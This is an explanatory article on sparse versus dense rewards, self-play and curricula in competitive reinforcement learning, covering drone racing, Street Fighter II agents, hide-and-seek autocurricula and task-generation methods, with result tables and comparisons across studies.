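| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | 50 |
| Crash that ends the flight | −2 |
| Each step in contact with something | −0.1 |
| Commanded rotation, each step | −0.15(ω²_roll + ω²_pitch) − 0.05ω²_yaw |

(The formula for rotation has a sign in print that would make it a bonus, but the text describes a term that saves energy.)

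Pasumarti and colleagues describe this as a sparse reward for winning the race, but it is a fairly frequent event reward. Both tracks have six gate passes per lap, and a solo drone takes about five or six seconds per lap, so it passes a gate about once a second, or every 40 to 55 decisions. The trained Quake agents captured a flag only about once every 280 steps. A drone that leads throughout a three-lap race collects 330 points before penalties, and one that follows it through every gate collects 90. Winning the race adds no points. The rotation penalty applies at nearly every step, which strictly makes the reward dense, but it gives the drone no information about where to fly.

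### Four ways to train a drone

The researchers compared four drones, each trained alone or against an opponent, with either the sparse reward or a dense one. The dense reward is progress, the number of metres the drone has just moved closer to the next gate. In races against an opponent, the dense reward also increases when the drone gains ground on the opponent.

The drones flew on two tracks, each with and without obstacles. The lemniscate track is a figure of eight, five metres across. It has five gates, and the drones cross one of them twice per lap. The complex track measures eight by seven metres and includes a split-S, a steep manoeuvre through a pair of gates. The obstacles force a drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The table shows how the solo drones did in 50 simulated runs of three laps on each course.

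| Course | Dense: lap time | Dense: runs completed | Sparse: lap time | Sparse: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Lemniscate, obstacles | none completed | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex, obstacles | none completed | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

The progress reward gave faster laps on open courses but failed completely on blocked ones. Ignoring discounting, a detour does not change the total reward, because losses and gains cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. But the drone loses reward first and earns it back only after getting round the obstacle, so a drone that has never managed this learns to keep pushing forward.

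In head-to-head races, the drone trained on the sparse reward against an opponent won 91.17% of the time on average, which matches 547 wins in 600 races, with 50 races against each of three rivals on each of four courses. This average overstates the method's advantage, because half of the races had obstacles, which neither of the drones trained on dense rewards could handle. Its results on open courses against the drone trained alone on the dense reward were more impressive. It won all 50 of those races on the lemniscate and 42 of 50 on the complex track. On the lemniscate, it won only 62% of its races against the drone trained alone on the sparse reward and 66% against the drone trained with an opponent on the dense reward. It often lost these races because the rival flew into it or behaved erratically.

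With the dense reward, the drone trained against an opponent often lost more races than the one trained alone. With the sparse reward, competition helped, and the drone trained against an opponent could handle obstacles that the one trained alone could not. Part of this gain may come from selection, because training a pair produces two policies and the researchers kept the one that had earned more reward.

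The training ran on DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). According to NCSA's *Mastering the Art of the Game*, the training used 10,240 simulated environments in parallel, which Loquercio considered especially important without a dense reward. The researchers don't give the total number of steps or hours, so we can't tell how much the sparser reward slowed training.

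### Races with real drones

The policies then flew 32-gram drones indoors without further training, while cameras tracked each drone's position. The competitively trained drone's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the solo drone trained with the dense reward. The competitively trained drone also crashed less and was the only one to complete the lemniscate track with obstacles. On the complex track, it won two of three races against that solo drone, and the third ended in a draw after a collision.

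It drew all three of its lemniscate races against the dense-reward drone that had trained with an opponent, although that drone lost to every other drone. The weaker drone flew so oddly that the stronger one crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start. Three races per pairing are too few to rank the methods, but these crashes point to a weakness of training against a single opponent.

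Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this weakness in simulated races between four drones. Drones that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the race on average. Geles and colleagues therefore trained a drone against its own earlier versions and a fixed pool of 20 other policies, which raised the figure to about 90%.

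Their drone learned from a dense progress reward, with much smaller terms for its place in the race and for keeping its distance. It finished ahead of a five-time Swiss champion in all five real one-on-one races, and the champion crashed on average about halfway through. Training took 200 million steps, or 27 hours on one GPU, excluding training for the 20 pool policies. A progress reward can still produce excellent racing where the way to the next gate is clear.

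### A reward for every blow

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *FightLadder*, a benchmark of five fighting games, and ran their experiments on Street Fighter II. Two characters fight until one has no health left or time runs out. The agent receives screen images and chooses a move every eight frames. The sparse reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

The researchers found that their baseline algorithms "could not effectively learn to behave well" from this reward, but they give no figures, and Ding repeats the statement in 2026 without adding any. They replaced it with

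r = α[λ × damage dealt − damage taken + bonus],

where α sets the overall scale and the bonus, paid at the end, is positive for a win and negative for a loss. In Street Fighter II, λ is 3, which encourages attack. If both fighters land a blow worth 10 points, each earns 3 × 10 − 10 = 20 before scaling. Both therefore gain from trading blows, which is the kind of shared gain OpenAI removed from its Dota 2 reward by subtracting the enemy's average.

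*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) compares frequent and sparse rewards in a simpler game, Atari Boxing, with bouts to ten points. A DQN agent rewarded for every hit did much better against a trained opponent than one rewarded only for the result. Being hit does little harm in this game, so rewarding aggression is unusually safe. Designers of fighting agents still rely on such intermediate rewards. The agent in *Faynt* (2026), which plays Super Smash Bros. Melee, earns 1 point for taking a life and 0.01 for each percentage point of damage, and loses the same amounts when its opponent does either. It also starts from a policy trained by imitation.

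An agent trained by PPO with the damage reward learned to beat each of Street Fighter's 12 built-in characters nearly every time. Li, Ding and colleagues then compared five ways of training two agents against each other, all starting from a policy already trained against the hardest built-in opponent. The last column shows how often a new agent beat the finished one after training specifically to do so.

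| Method | Opponents during training | Steps, left player | Best Elo, left / right | New agent's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | Current opponent | 46 million | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | Current opponent, with one side learning more slowly | 51 million | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | Earlier versions, equally often | 262 million | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
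| Policy-space response oracles | Earlier versions, in the proportions of a Nash equilibrium | 176 million | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | A mixture like AlphaStar's | 647 million | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent | none | none | 1,395 / 1,541 | not tested |

Only the left-hand league agent was rated above the built-in opponent on its side. The dense reward was enough for the agents to learn to fight, but after hundreds of millions of steps of competition, every agent still had weaknesses that a dedicated opponent could find. People beat them fairly consistently by blocking and then using well-timed low kicks.

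### Why the results differ

A fighting-game agent rewarded only for the result gets no reward until the round ends, while a racing drone passes a gate every second. Straka and colleagues showed with their Generals.io agent that learning is still possible when the wait is long. They did not need potential-based shaping, which an earlier agent for that game had used. The earlier agent's designers reported that without shaping, self-play led to a rash strategy that was easy to exploit.

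Discounting may matter more than length in Street Fighter. FightLadder uses a discount factor of 0.94, and its agents make 7.5 decisions per second at 60 frames a second, so ten seconds before the end of a round, the result counts for 1% of its value. If the researchers used the same setting in their trials of the sparse reward, those agents could have learned only from the last few seconds. Discounting similarly limited the Quake agent that learned nothing from match results.

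How often random play is rewarded does not explain why the sparse reward worked better in drone racing than in Street Fighter, because it would predict the opposite. Nearly every round of Street Fighter has a winner, so two beginners would each win about half. An untrained drone has to learn to stay in the air before it can pass a gate on purpose, yet even the solo drones learned from the sparse reward on three of the four courses. A beginner facing a strong built-in fighter would lose every round, but Li, Ding and colleagues do not say which opponent they used when the sparse reward failed.

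FightLadder runs at 1,936 frames a second, which allows about 242 decisions a second and is 13 times the speed of the current version of SMAC. But in the league, for example, each learner used only 24 copies of the game, with 512 decisions from each copy in every update. If a round lasts a minute, that gives about 27 wins and losses per update. By comparison, competent drones in 10,240 parallel races would pass more than 10,000 gates in one second of simulated flight.

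Drones trained alone also learned, so an improving opponent explains why one drone beat another, but not why the drones learned at all. FightLadder did not report a test of self-play from scratch on the sparse reward. A fighting-game agent also has to learn to interpret images, while a drone receives positions and speeds as numbers.

The most likely explanation is how often the agent is rewarded, together with the amount of data. A reward for passing gates is more like a reward for landing blows than one for winning a match. The drone study is good evidence that rewarding events can work better than rewarding every metre of progress, but Generals.io is much better evidence than the drone study that agents can learn from results alone.

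### Opponents that set harder tasks

Competition still has an advantage over a fixed reward, because self-play makes the task harder without anyone designing the next stage. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) calls this an autocurriculum and demonstrates it in simulated hide-and-seek. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in using ramps, and 10 million episodes later, the hiders were locking the ramps away. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were riding on boxes to reach the shelters, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

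Nobody rewarded the agents for using objects, but the reward was not sparse. After a preparation period, each agent received +1 or −1 at every step, depending on whether any hider was visible. Rising difficulty also doesn't help a beginner find its first reward. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle and take penalty kicks. Random movements almost never won, so they gave the agents a dense reward for skills such as standing and walking, and faded it out over the first 10 to 15% of training. Agents that kept the dense reward throughout lost to those that switched to competing for the win. One kicker that kept it, for example, learned to carry the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

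*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a strategy game. Agents trained from scratch on the game's result won no games against a test opponent, and those trained only on a dense reward won about half. Agents trained first on the dense reward, then on a reward for owning more cities, and finally on the game's result won more than 90%.

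The choice of opponents also matters. When two agents always faced each other's latest version, one often gained an early lead and the other never caught up. In humanoid wrestling, Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained this way won 25% of their matches against agents trained with other choices of opponent, compared with 63% for agents that trained against versions from the more recent half of training. Very old versions were poor opponents because an untrained humanoid falls over by itself.

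### Tasks made to order

A program can also generate the rising difficulty directly. Collaborative Multi-dimensional Course Learning, which Lin, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CCL*, does this for teams that receive 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise:

1. It starts with a population of easy tasks, in which each agent's goal is very close to its starting position.
2. The agents train on a sample of these tasks, and the program records how often they succeed at each.
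3. It scores each task by how near its success rate is to 50%. For tasks outside the sample, it averages the scores of the most similar tasks the agents have tried.
4. It creates new tasks by changing existing ones or combining pairs. When it combines two tasks, it decides separately for each agent whether to move that agent's goal, so one agent's part can get harder while another's stays the same.
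5. It mixes in older tasks so that the agents do not forget them.

The printed score is 1/(1 + e^(−2|r − 0.5|)), where r is the success rate. It is lowest when r is 50%, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues describe, so the minus sign in the exponent is probably a mistake. Preferring tasks that succeed half the time has the same purpose as matching players by skill.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on five cooperative tasks, with three training runs each. Direct training succeeded at most 2% of the time, the best earlier way of generating tasks 90 to 95%, and their method 95 to 99%. Most of the gain came from training on a suitable sequence of tasks, and the new way of generating them added four to nine percentage points.

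Two of the five tasks took place in a hide-and-seek environment, and one of them required the agents to use a ramp. The designer had set this goal in advance, whereas Baker and colleagues' seekers discovered ramps because the hiders had built shelters. A task generator can bring agents to a known goal through easier versions of it, but it must be able to set up those versions and measure how similar they are. Competition requires neither and can produce strategies the designer did not expect, but nobody controls which skills the agents learn or when. Lin and colleagues have not tested their method in competitive games.

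Akgün (2025), in *Curriculum-Based Iterative Self-Play for Scalable Multi-Drone Racing*, combined self-play with a five-stage curriculum of rising speeds and stricter penalties. On a simulated ring track with four drones, 93.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with none when training began at the last stage. The gap was smaller on a figure-of-eight track, at 97% against 30%. Akgün calls the reward sparse, but the drones were rewarded at every step for progress towards the gate, so they benefited from starting with easier races even with a dense reward. Geles and colleagues also began with an easier task, in which the gates were twice the normal size and the opponents were invisible and impossible to hit, so each drone could learn to fly the course before racing anyone.
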